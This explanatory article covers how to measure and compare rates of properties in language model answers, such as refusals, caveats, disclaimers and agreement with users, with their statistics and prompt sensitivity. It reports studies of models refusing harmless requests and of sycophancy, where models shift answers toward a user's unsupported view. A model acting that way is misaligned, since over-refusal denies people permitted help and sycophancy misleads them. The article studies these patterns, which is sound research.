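# How consistent are language model outputs across tasks and prompt setups, and how can real differences be told from chance?

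## What does it mean to say that 25% of a model's answers contain something?

A language model is a program that produces text in response to a request. To learn how a model behaves, people often give it a set of requests and report the percentage of its answers that contain a particular kind of content, such as a refusal, a warning or agreement with the user. This percentage is the property rate. Software now does most of the counting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) uses the term "automated evaluations" for tests in which a program, often another language model, grades the answers.

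The percentage of a model's answers that contain something depends on the model, but also on which requests the evaluator chose, how the evaluator worded them, and what counted as containing it.

### From a request to a percentage

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a large audit of mental health advice, shows the whole procedure. It measured, among other things, how often models tell people to see a professional. The researchers wrote 19 short case descriptions, put each into three voices (a clinician, a relative, the person with the problem) and attached five questions to each version, which gave 285 prompts. They sent every prompt three times to each of 41 models and collected 35,055 answers. A language model then labeled each answer for whether it recommended consulting a professional and whether it disclaimed the authority to give medical advice. The recommendation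 appeared in 85% of the answers and the disclaimer in 11%.

Each of the 285 prompts is a task, which is a single request to the model and the unit that an evaluator samples and counts. The choice of tasks determines what the percentage measures. Seventeen of the 19 cases describe conditions for which it would be reasonable to consider treatment, so the 85% is weak evidence about how models respond to milder worries. Evaluators seldom choose tasks at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and found that 17.1% used any random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain, and 27.0% did so in part.

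The setup is everything the evaluator chooses besides the task: the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), the wording, the answer format, the sampling settings and any tools. It also includes what the evaluator leaves out. Flathers and colleagues, for example, sent no system prompt and kept each developer's default settings. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) put 227 real patient queries to four models under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Neither choice is wrong, but a hospital that deploys a model with two pages of instructions has a third setup, which neither study measured.

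The model itself may change over time. Only five of the 41 models in the mental health audit had a dated version that the team could pin, and developers can update some of the others without notice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) says that identical requests can get different answers partly because a cloud provider may release a new version under an old name.

The percentage also depends on which answers count. Flathers and colleagues accepted only answers that were complete, free of errors and not empty, and when an answer hit the length limit, they ran the prompt again with a higher one. If they had kept the cut-off answers, they would have missed any advice in a lost final paragraph. Another common rule is to exclude refusals, which changes the denominator.

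The detector is the rule, person or model that decides whether an answer contains the property. A detector that is a language model is called a judge. How the detector defines the property can change the result more than any other step. The 85% and the 11% above come from the same answers, and only the definition differs. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional, and deliberately excluded advice to see a doctor. On 500 medical questions, they found such statements in 26.3% of answers from a 2022 model and 0.97% of answers from 2025 models. Reis and colleagues placed disclaimers and referrals on a single scale and found that 97% of 908 answers told the patient to consult a professional. Both studies tested Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues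 found no disclaimers in its answers to medical questions, while Reis and colleagues found explicit or urgent referrals in 89% of its answers. The questions also differed, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap, but a reader who saw only the label "disclaimer rate" would think one of the teams had made a mistake. Detectors also make errors under their own definitions. In a hand-checked sample from the mental health audit, the judge found advice to consult a professional in 85% of answers, while human coders found it in 74%.

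An overall percentage is an average, so it depends on how much weight each type of question gets. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 300 answers to 30 questions about low back pain, 25 in text only and five with images. Overall, 73.67% of the answers carried a health disclaimer, with a rate of 82.8% on the text questions and 28% on the image questions. With 15 questions of each type and the same two rates, the overall figure would have been 55.4%.

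### Why the same request can get a different answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoding procedure picks one token. That token joins the text, and the cycle starts again. The conversion is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the evaluator or the provider chooses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens and scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities come to 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The software then draws at random in those proportions, so the system looks up the order about 64 times in 100 and escalates the case about 20 times.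 Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the leading token to 0.869, and raising it to 2 lowers that token to 0.453. Because every later token depends on the text so far, one different draw near the start can send the whole answer down another path, with or without a warning at the end of it.

Even at temperature zero, where the procedure always takes the most likely token, the same prompt can still produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test that sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that.

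The answers differ because computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes that order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to change which one ranks higher. Once the researchers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same, although generation was slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. In that mode, each set of 50 trials of a prompt produced a single answer, compared with as many as 18 different answers in the normal mode. Evaluators who use a model through a commercial service usually can't turn on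 such a mode, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still treats the effect as a problem for anyone who relies on temperature zero. When the temperature is above zero, rounding noticeably shifts token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly changes those near 0 or 1, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). It therefore adds variation mainly where random sampling already produces a lot of it.

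### An evaluation as an experiment

A property rate therefore depends on chance in two ways, through which tasks are in the set and which answers the model happens to give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles both with standard experimental statistics. Miller assumes that the tasks in an evaluation were drawn at random from a much larger population of tasks that nobody has seen in full, so the percentage measured on them is an estimate of the rate in that population.

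This view was new to the field mainly because evaluators had treated scores as exact. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test to compare results. The statistics were old, and Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, cites warnings from 2018 and 2020 about missing statistical tests and test sets that were too small. But Miller worked out the formulas for language model evaluations as a whole.

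In Miller's notation the score on task i is

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

For a yes-or-no property, sᵢ is 1 if the answer contains it and 0 if not. xᵢ is the average score the model would get on that task over endless repetitions, which equals the chance that any one answer contains the property. εᵢ is the difference, due to chance, between a particular answer's score and that average. If a model has a 70% chance of adding a warning on some task, xᵢ is 0.7, and εᵢ is +0.3 when the model adds the warning and −0.7 when it does not.

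Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of ε, because this changes the thing under study. Suppose each answer is a single token, yes or no, and the chance of a yes is spread evenly across tasks from one third to one. At temperature 1, the average rate of yes answers is two thirds. At temperature zero, every task with a chance above one half always gets a yes and every other task always gets a no, so the rate rises to three quarters.

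The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, when sampling is the only cause of the gap. A single yes-or-no result with rate p has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the square root brings it back to the scale of the rate itself:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The evaluator does not know the true p, so they use the observed rate instead. For a rate of 25% on 20 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 20) = 0.097, or 9.7 percentage points. With 2,000 tasks, a hundred times as many, the standard error would be a tenth as large, just under 1 percentage point.

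The usual 95% interval is calculated from the standard error (SE) as p ± 1.96 × SE. For 25% on 20 tasks, it runs from 6% to 44%. If the study were repeated many times, 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate. The formula relies on a large number of independently drawn tasks, so small sets require other methods.

Whether an evaluator needs to consider a larger population of tasks depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to the share of answers that have some property. If a company will only ever send a model the same 20 requests,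 it needs the rate for those 20, and its uncertainty comes from the answers alone. The claim that a model "adds warnings to 25% of its answers" also covers requests outside the tested set, so the interval has to be wider to allow for the choice of tasks. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

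Miller's assumption that tasks are drawn at random is an idealization, since few evaluators choose them that way. The standard error covers only the chance variation from random sampling. If an evaluator picked mostly medical questions and then generalized to all questions, the formula would give a small standard error that left out the error caused by that selection.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an evaluator wants to know how often a model adds a caveat, meaning a warning that the answer may be wrong, incomplete or no substitute for an expert. The evaluator writes 20 tasks, four in each of five categories. The model answers every task once under a plain setup and once under a cautious setup, which differs only by adding a system prompt with instructions to be cautious.

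| Task category (4 tasks each) | Caveats, plain setup | Caveats, cautious setup | Tasks that gained a caveat | Tasks that lost one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Summaries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fiction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 tasks | 5 (25%) | 8 (40%) | 4 | 1 |

The categories may differ. Under the plain setup, three of the four advice answers contain a caveat, and none of the eight code and fiction answers do. But each category has only four answers, so changing one answer moves its rate by 25 points.

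The overall rate of caveats rose by 15 points with the system prompt. The whole change comes from five tasks, since four had a caveat under both setups and 11 under neither. One of the five, a summary, lost its caveat even though the prompt asks for caution. The prompt may have that effect on summaries, or the loss may be chance, since it is only one answer.

The model answered each task only once per setup, so the table cannot show how often a result would change if the same setup were run again. In other studies, the amount of variation between runs has differed. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one configuration of 95 tasks for models that use software tools. The share of tasks solved ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because the judge drew up new grading criteria on every run. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model, reports three runs of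 each benchmark that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The least stable benchmark, with an average standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs, had 100 questions. The invented study has 20, so one changed answer moves its overall rate by 5 points.

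## How much do property rates differ between kinds of task?

In the invented study's plain setup, caveats were common in advice and absent from code and fiction. Gaps this wide also occur in real evaluations. In one, a model refused 80% of the harmless questions of one type and none of another, under the same setup and labeling rules.

A difference in property rates between two kinds of task may mean that the model behaves differently on them. It can also arise because one kind gives the property more opportunities to appear, or because the researchers defined the property differently for each kind.

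### Refusals

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested how often models refuse requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about strangling a tangled mess of Christmas lights. They used language models to draft the prompts, corrected them by hand and kept 340 harmless ones of 12 types. Four models answered each prompt at temperature zero. The researchers read every answer and labeled it as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. The table combines partial and full refusals for eight of the types.

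| Type of harmless prompt (number) | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.3 | Qwen2-VL | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions (25) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong emotion (35) | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Facts about public figures (25) | 0% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Figurative language (25) | 4% | 4% | 48% | 12% |
| Moral dilemmas (35) | 0% | 9% | 3% | 29% |
| Violent words in a safe context (25) | 16% | 16% | 44% | 36% |
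| Role play (35) | 0% | 9% | 57% | 43% |
| Private facts about fictional characters (25) | 24% | 16% | 52% | 80% |
| All 12 types (340) | 4% | 5% | 27% | 21% |

When a type of task has 25 prompts, one answer changes the rate by 4 points, so a difference between 0% and 4% means very little. DeepSeek-Coder's gap between 8% and 80% is a difference of 18 answers out of 25. It is also easy to mistake one category's rate for the overall rate. The paper's text gives Qwen2-VL's overall refusal rate as 57.2%, which is its rate for role-play, while the total in the paper's table is 27.4%.

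In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested fewer models on far more prompts. They sent 11,712 prompts about food to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used keyword rules to sort the answers by degree of refusal. Each prompt joined a context, such as a statement that the user has anorexia, to a request, such as a question about eating butter. A context counted as risky if it disclosed an eating disorder or used a misleading frame, such as a claim to be a doctor. A request counted as risky if it asked for something like a day's meals under 1,000 calories. When both parts were neutral, Qwen and Llama never fully refused and Gemma fully refused 5% of the time. When both were risky, Qwen fully refused 70% of the time, Gemma 83% and Llama 97%.

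The form of the request also affected how often the models refused, but the direction of the effect differed by model. Qwen fully refused 4% of requests for information, such as a meal plan, and 59% of requests for permission to eat something. Gemma fully refused 94% of the information requests and 83% of the permission requests, and Llama refused 72% and 56%. An evaluator who tested only Qwen would conclude that asking for permission makes refusal much more likely, which is the opposite of the pattern in Gemma and Llama.

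Qwen's refusal rates are uncertain because they don't fit the results from a hand-labeled subset. Two annotators labeled 268 answers, and the keyword rules matched their labels in 99.6% of cases. Qwen refused none of the 45 prompts with a risky context in that subset. In the full set, the rules classified its answers to such prompts as refusals 46% of the time when the request was neutral and 70% when it was risky. At those rates, a random sample of 45 would almost never contain zero refusals. The subset may hold a larger share of information requests, which Qwen seldom refused, or the rules may fail on answers unlike those in the subset. Pucci and colleagues also developed the rules on the same 268 answers, so the 99.6% may overstate their accuracy elsewhere.

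### Agreement with the user

Models tend to shift their answers toward whatever view the user expresses, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured it on three kinds of task with 500 prompts each:

- Moral judgment: Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they were in the wrong.
- Preference: pairs of answers to a question, from which the model picks the better one.
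- Debate: contested questions, such as whether video games make children smarter.

Six models had to reply with a single token, such as "yes" or "no". Each prompt contained a nudge toward one answer ("It's certainly A") or away from it ("It's certainly not A"), but no evidence for the nudge. The 12 versions of the nudge varied in grammar and in how sure the user sounded.

The score compares how often the model gives the chosen answer after each nudge:

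S = log₁₀ [ (P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ) ]

P₊ is the share of prompts on which the model gives that answer after a nudge toward it, and P₋ is the share after a nudge away from it. The constant τ, one millionth, prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the direction of the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the answer was ten times as common after a nudge toward it. These are the averages over the 12 versions:

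| Model | Moral judgment | Preference | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.52 | 1.35 | 0.39 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

All six models scored higher on preference questions than on moral judgment, although Llama's two scores were practically equal. Bhalla and Gligorić suggest that preference questions are the most ambiguous and so leave the most room for influence, but they did not test this. Scores on debate questions followed no common pattern. Three models scored highest on them, while Claude Haiku moved slightly against the user.

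The score is a ratio, so it does not show how many answers changed. A nudge that raises an answer's share from 45% to 90% scores 0.30, and so does one that raises it from 1% to 2%, although the first changes 45 times as many answers. A difference between two columns may therefore reflect how common the chosen answer was before the nudge.

### Forced choices and realistic writing

Tests like these make the model choose from a short list, while most people ask it to write text. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) suggests that results from one format may not carry over to the other. The study covered gender stereotypes about 40 occupations in seven models that are now long out of date. Its short tests measured the probability of single words, such as "he" or "she" after the name of an occupation. Its realistic tasks asked for bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product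 users and exercises for English learners. For each task and occupation, the researchers generated 30 or 64 texts, depending on the model family, and counted male and female pronouns.

They then checked whether the short tests pick out the least biased model. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one showed the least bias on all three short tests. The realistic tasks allow nine comparisons, with three measures on each of three tasks, and the middle model was least biased in two. Picking one of the three models at random would be right in three of nine on average. The realistic tasks also agreed little with one another, even though all of them used the same pronoun count. With only three or four sizes per family, these results are weak evidence that the short tests and realistic tasks are unrelated, but they don't support using one in place of the other.

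Research on political opinions has relied heavily on survey questions with fixed answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found that the stances models pick in multiple-choice tests often differ from those they express in open-ended answers. For this reason, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on that paper, used requests for writing instead in *IssueBench*. They took 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates from real conversations with chatbots, and gave each issue a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". They used 1,000 of the templates in their experiments and collected five answers to each prompt from each of eight 2024 models. A language model then judged the stance of every text.

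IssueBench shows that models' stances differ greatly across realistic writing tasks, depending on the issue. On same-sex marriage, the share of texts in favor exceeded the share against by 91 to 95 percentage points, depending on the model. On the death penalty, the share against exceeded the share in favor by 47 to 51 points. GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 neutrally worded issues, and that stance was positive or negative on 111 of them and neutral on 69. A single figure for a model's political lean would therefore depend heavily on which issues it included. IssueBench has no multiple-choice version of its issues, so it cannot show how much results differ between formats.

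SWAY tests six newer models, but only with questions that force a choice between two answers. Bhalla and Gligorić chose this format so that they would not need a judge to interpret free text. Their scores therefore don't measure how much the same models would defer to the user in an essay or a letter.

### Hedging and formatting

The same writing tasks show how hedging depends on the request. Röttger and colleagues counted a text as hedged if it took one side overwhelmingly but briefly mentioned the other. They then counted the issues on which at least half of a model's texts hedged in the direction requested:

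| Model | Asked to write positively | Asked to write negatively |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 of 212 issues | 24 of 212 issues |
| OLMo-2-13B | 68 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 53 | 67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 | 86 |

Llama and OLMo hedged praise more often than criticism, and the other two did the reverse. These counts are less reliable than the counts of positive and negative stances, because the judge most often erred by confusing hedged texts with one-sided ones. Its accuracy score on 500 hand-labeled answers (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when the researchers merged the two labels.

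Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, measured hedging and formatting on a wider range of requests: 80 from MT-Bench and 188 from OASST1, two collections of general chatbot prompts. They counted answers that expressed uncertainty or included disclaimers, and answers that used bullet points, tables or emojis. Because they were studying how further training changes a model, they pooled the requests and reported changes relative to the original model. After training on example answers that were half legal and half general, formatting fell by 41% in Llama models, 47% in Gemma models and 7% in Qwen models. A relative fall of 41% could mean a drop from 80% of answers to 47%, or from 5% to 3%. The study shows that these habits are easy to change, but not how much they differ between tasks such as advice and code.

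### Whether one category predicts another

If a model's rate on one kind of task predicted its rate on another, an evaluator could test a few kinds and infer the rest. The correlation between the two rates measures how well one predicts the other. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Results under one wording of an issue predicted results under another fairly well. For GPT-4o-mini, Röttger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 across 212 issues between the share of wholly positive texts under the neutral wording and the same share under the positive wording. This correlation accounts for only about 55% of the variation between issues. The share of wholly positive texts under the neutral wording also had a correlation of −0.65 with the share of wholly negative texts under the negative wording, so the more favorably the model wrote about an issue by default,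 the less often it tended to produce a purely critical text on request.

There is much weaker evidence that a model's score on one kind of task predicts its score on another. The rank correlations between the six models' average SWAY scores are 0.26 for moral judgment and preference, 0.54 for moral judgment and debate, and −0.37 for preference and debate. Claude Haiku had the second-highest score on preference and the lowest on debate. But with only six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so all three values are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

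A change in one property does not reliably predict a change in another either. Thede and colleagues correlated the changes in their measures across models, subject areas and training methods. Ignoring sign, the median correlation was 0.21, and 67% of the pairs were below 0.3. Answer length, formatting and consistency over several turns of a conversation were among the few measures that changed together.

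A category's rate in one model can be a better guide to its rate in another model. Röttger and colleagues compared the mix of stances between every pair of models with a measure that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The least similar pair differed by only 0.02 on average across the neutrally worded issues. The largest exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics, on which Qwen, the only model developed mainly in China, wrote less critically than the others. In the refusal test by Yuan and colleagues, questions about fictional characters had the highest or second-highest rate in all four models. This similarity does not always hold, since the models went in opposite directions on the requests for information and permission about food.

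### Why the rates differ

A change in the model's behavior is easiest to establish when the tasks are nearly identical and the detector is the same. Pucci and colleagues built 1,816 prompts for each of six eating disorder names from the same templates, so that only the name differed. Llama fully refused 82% of the prompts that mentioned anorexia nervosa and 41% of those that mentioned binge eating disorder. Whether the model should treat the two conditions differently is a clinical question, since the same food advice may carry different risks for each.

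In other cases, rates differ because some tasks give a model more reason to show the property than others do. Llama-3.1-8B refused at least half of the requests on 24 issues in IssueBench when the wording was positive, on four when it was negative and on one when it was neutral. IssueBench includes 25 issues such as racism and domestic violence, and a model has more reason to refuse to praise these than to criticize them. The higher count for positive wording therefore does not mean that the model is generally more reluctant to write positive texts.

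One property of an answer can also limit the occasion for another. Pucci and colleagues measured the share of diet-related words in each answer, such as those about calories, restriction and "healthy" foods. Between the wholly neutral and the wholly risky prompts, this share fell from 8.9% to 1.0% for Gemma, from 9.4% to 0.5% for Llama and from 9.1% to 3.0% for Qwen. Refusals alone could account for most of the drop, because a model that refuses to give a meal plan has little occasion to mention calories. If full refusals contained no diet words and all other answers contained as many as the answers to neutral prompts, the shares would have fallen to about 1.5%, 0.3% and 2.8%. The answers that did give advice may therefore have contained nearly as much diet language as those to neutral prompts, so the drop may not mean that the models chose their words more carefully when the user was vulnerable.

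The definition of the property can also create a gap. In the refusal test by Yuan and colleagues, models are asked for Harry Potter's social security number. No such number exists, so "I don't know" is a correct answer, but the labeling rules count it as a partial refusal. Under these rules, DeepSeek-R1 refused 24% of the questions about fictional characters and none of those about public figures. Counting only full refusals lowers the 24% to 8% (two of 25 answers) and lowers Llama-3.3's rate for fictional characters from 16% to 4% (one answer). Some of the partial refusals may have been genuine, so the rule may not explain the whole drop. It explains little of DeepSeek-Coder's rate, since 64% of its answers were full refusals. For moral dilemmas, the researchers relaxed the rules and counted any helpful guidance as full compliance, which lowers the refusal rate for that category.

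In SWAY, the choice of the constant τ has a similar effect. Mistral's average of 1.35 on preference tasks includes one score of 5.97. With 500 prompts, the smallest share above zero is 0.2%, so a score above 2.7 is possible only if the model never gave the chosen answer after a nudge away from it. In that case, the score depends on τ. If τ were one thousandth instead of one millionth, the same answers would score 2.97 and Mistral's average would drop to about 1.1, which would still be the highest of the six, but with a lead over the next model about 40% smaller. The nudges also differ between the tasks. In the preference task they name the answer directly, while in the debate task they state that something is or is not "the case". Some debate questions offer two alternatives, such as whether cancel culture promotes accountability or suppresses free speech, so it is unclear which answer the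 nudge supports.

### One overall rate or one for each category

An overall rate is more precise than a category rate because it uses all the answers. In the refusal test, one changed answer moves the total by 0.3 percentage points and the rate for a category of 25 prompts by 4. The total can also fairly summarize a comparison between models. Qwen2-VL refused more often than DeepSeek-Coder in seven of the 12 categories and equally often in three, so its higher total doesn't come from one unusual category. An evaluator who commits to a single figure in advance also can't pick the most striking of the 12 category results afterward.

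An overall rate is much less useful when categories differ widely or move in opposite directions. In the eating-disorder study, 64% of all answers across the three models counted as full refusals under the rules. But 93% of the prompts named an eating disorder. The rate was 69% for those prompts and 3% for the rest, so the 64% mainly reflects how many prompts of each kind the researchers wrote.

Averages can also hide changes. Thede and colleagues found models whose average over all benchmarks hardly moved after further training, while some groups of abilities became clearly worse. One Qwen model with 80 billion parameters gained 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but lost 16.4% on multilingual tasks. That loss would matter to someone who needed the model in Hindi but not to someone who planned to use it only in English.

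An overall rate is therefore most useful when the mix of tasks resembles the intended use and the categories have similar rates. Otherwise, readers need the rate for each category, the number of tasks behind it and any rule that applied only to that category. For categories as small as those in the invented study, plain counts are clearer than percentages because readers can see how little evidence there is from "three of four advice answers" but not from "75%".

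## How much do property rates change with the prompt and the rest of the setup?

In the invented study, the cautious system prompt raised the rate of caveats from 25% to 40%. A rise is unsurprising because the evaluator asked for caution, although 20 tasks may be too few to distinguish it from chance. If the rate rose as much after a switch from colons to dashes in the prompt, that would be a reason to distrust the evaluation.

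Changes that preserve a setup's meaning, such as a new layout, a paraphrase or a different order of answer options, should leave the property rate unchanged. A model may reasonably respond to changes that add information, such as a system prompt about safety or a user's plea for reassurance, so for these the evaluator has to judge whether the rate moved in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount.

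### Changes that preserve the meaning

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews several early studies which found that formatting alone could greatly change results. Sclar and colleagues (2024) varied only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy, the property rate for correct answers. That gap is the most extreme case, and it comes from models that are now long out of date. Part of such a gap may also come from the scoring, since a strict rule can miss a correct answer in an unexpected layout. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrases on 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that the choice of paraphrase could change how the models ranked.

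More recent results range from large effects to almost none. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports the accuracy of small open models on 2,365 multiple-choice questions under 32 configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of solved examples in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best and worst configurations were 26 points apart. Qwen2-0.5B had almost the same average accuracy, 61%, but a range of only 8 points. The number of solved examples accounted for 73% of the variance between configurations for Qwen2.5-0.5B, while wording accounted for 71% for Qwen2-0.5B. Solved examples provide information about the task, so most of the 26-point range does not reflect sensitivity to paraphrasing. In a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy averaged 89% and varied by 4 points. The order of the options had almost no effect on accuracy in any of the three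 models.

In one of the more stable cases, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers paraphrased all 18 items of a questionnaire and gave both versions to eight models, with ten runs of the paraphrased one. The 32 average scores were nearly the same for both versions, with a correlation of 0.99 and a mean difference of 0.15 points on the questionnaire's scale. Each score averages several items and repeated runs, which cancels much of the variation in single answers. The result supports using these averages, but the answer to a single item could still change when it is paraphrased.

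In the four models Sadrieh studied, an average of 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example. A given wording was rarely the best or the worst on every example. A paraphrase may gain some answers and lose others without changing the average, so an evaluator who compares only the two overall rates would underestimate how many answers depend on the wording.

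*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, mainly measures this kind of inconsistency. It has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the versions in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

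This drop doesn't isolate the effect of wording. A stricter standard lowers the score even if wording has no effect. For example, a model that succeeds on 97% of tries, with failures scattered at random, succeeds four times in a row only 89% of the time. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that the versions change the wording, the objects or the layout, and a picture with different objects is a different task. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam concentrates on weak spots. Still, the result shows that even models released in 2026 can have a very high average and failures on one family in seven.

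### System prompts and refusals

If a new system prompt about safety makes a model refuse a larger share of harmful requests, the model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used signal detection theory to separate these possibilities.

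The method starts from two property rates. The hit rate H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of safe requests that it refuses. A function called z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Two formulas then combine the positions:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(FA) ]

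The first quantity, d′ ("d prime"), is discriminability. It is 0 when the model refuses safe and unsafe requests equally often, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The second, c, is the criterion, which measures how reluctant the model is to refuse anything. A lower c means more refusals of both kinds. Three invented system prompts show how the measures behave:

| Invented prompt | Refusals of unsafe requests | Refusals of safe requests | d′ | c |
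|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Strict | 91% | 22% | 2.11 | −0.28 |
| Discerning | 91% | 10% | 2.62 | −0.03 |

For the plain prompt, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c is −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. The strict and discerning prompts both raise refusals of unsafe requests by 11 points, so an evaluator who tested only unsafe requests would see no difference between them. With the strict prompt, refusals of safe requests more than double and d′ stays almost the same. Only the discerning prompt makes the model better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

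Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families. The families told the model to give priority to one of these aims:

- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
- asking for clarification
- relying on evidence
- following higher-ranking instructions over lower-ranking ones
- ignoring instructions inside quoted or retrieved text
- offering safe help in place of harmful help
- analyzing harmful text without acting on it

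Each prompt family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. Vague prompts stated a priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), explicit prompts added conditions for applying it, and the clearest prompts also included instructions for doubtful cases. Ten open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files, were given the same 850 requests (600 unsafe and 250 safe) under each prompt. Three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were too expensive to test this way, so the analysis of their refusals uses only 28 to 30 requests.

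A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged every answer without seeing the request or the system prompt. It counted an answer as a refusal only if the answer offered no concrete safe alternative. If a model declined to explain how to make a weapon and suggested a museum instead, its answer would not count as a refusal.

The effect sizes below are partial eta squared, which is the variation one factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation no factor explains. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the values for different factors do not add up to 1.

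| Factor | Effect on discriminability (d′) | Effect on criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt. Prompt family and clarity level mainly changed the criterion, c. Average c was 0.553 under prompts to answer directly and 0.302 under prompts to refuse, and all 13 models had a lower c under the prompts to refuse. Average sensitivity, d′, varied only from 2.25 under the evidence prompts to 2.46 under the prompts to answer directly.

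For a model with the average d′ of about 2.37, the refusal prompts' shift in c from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%.

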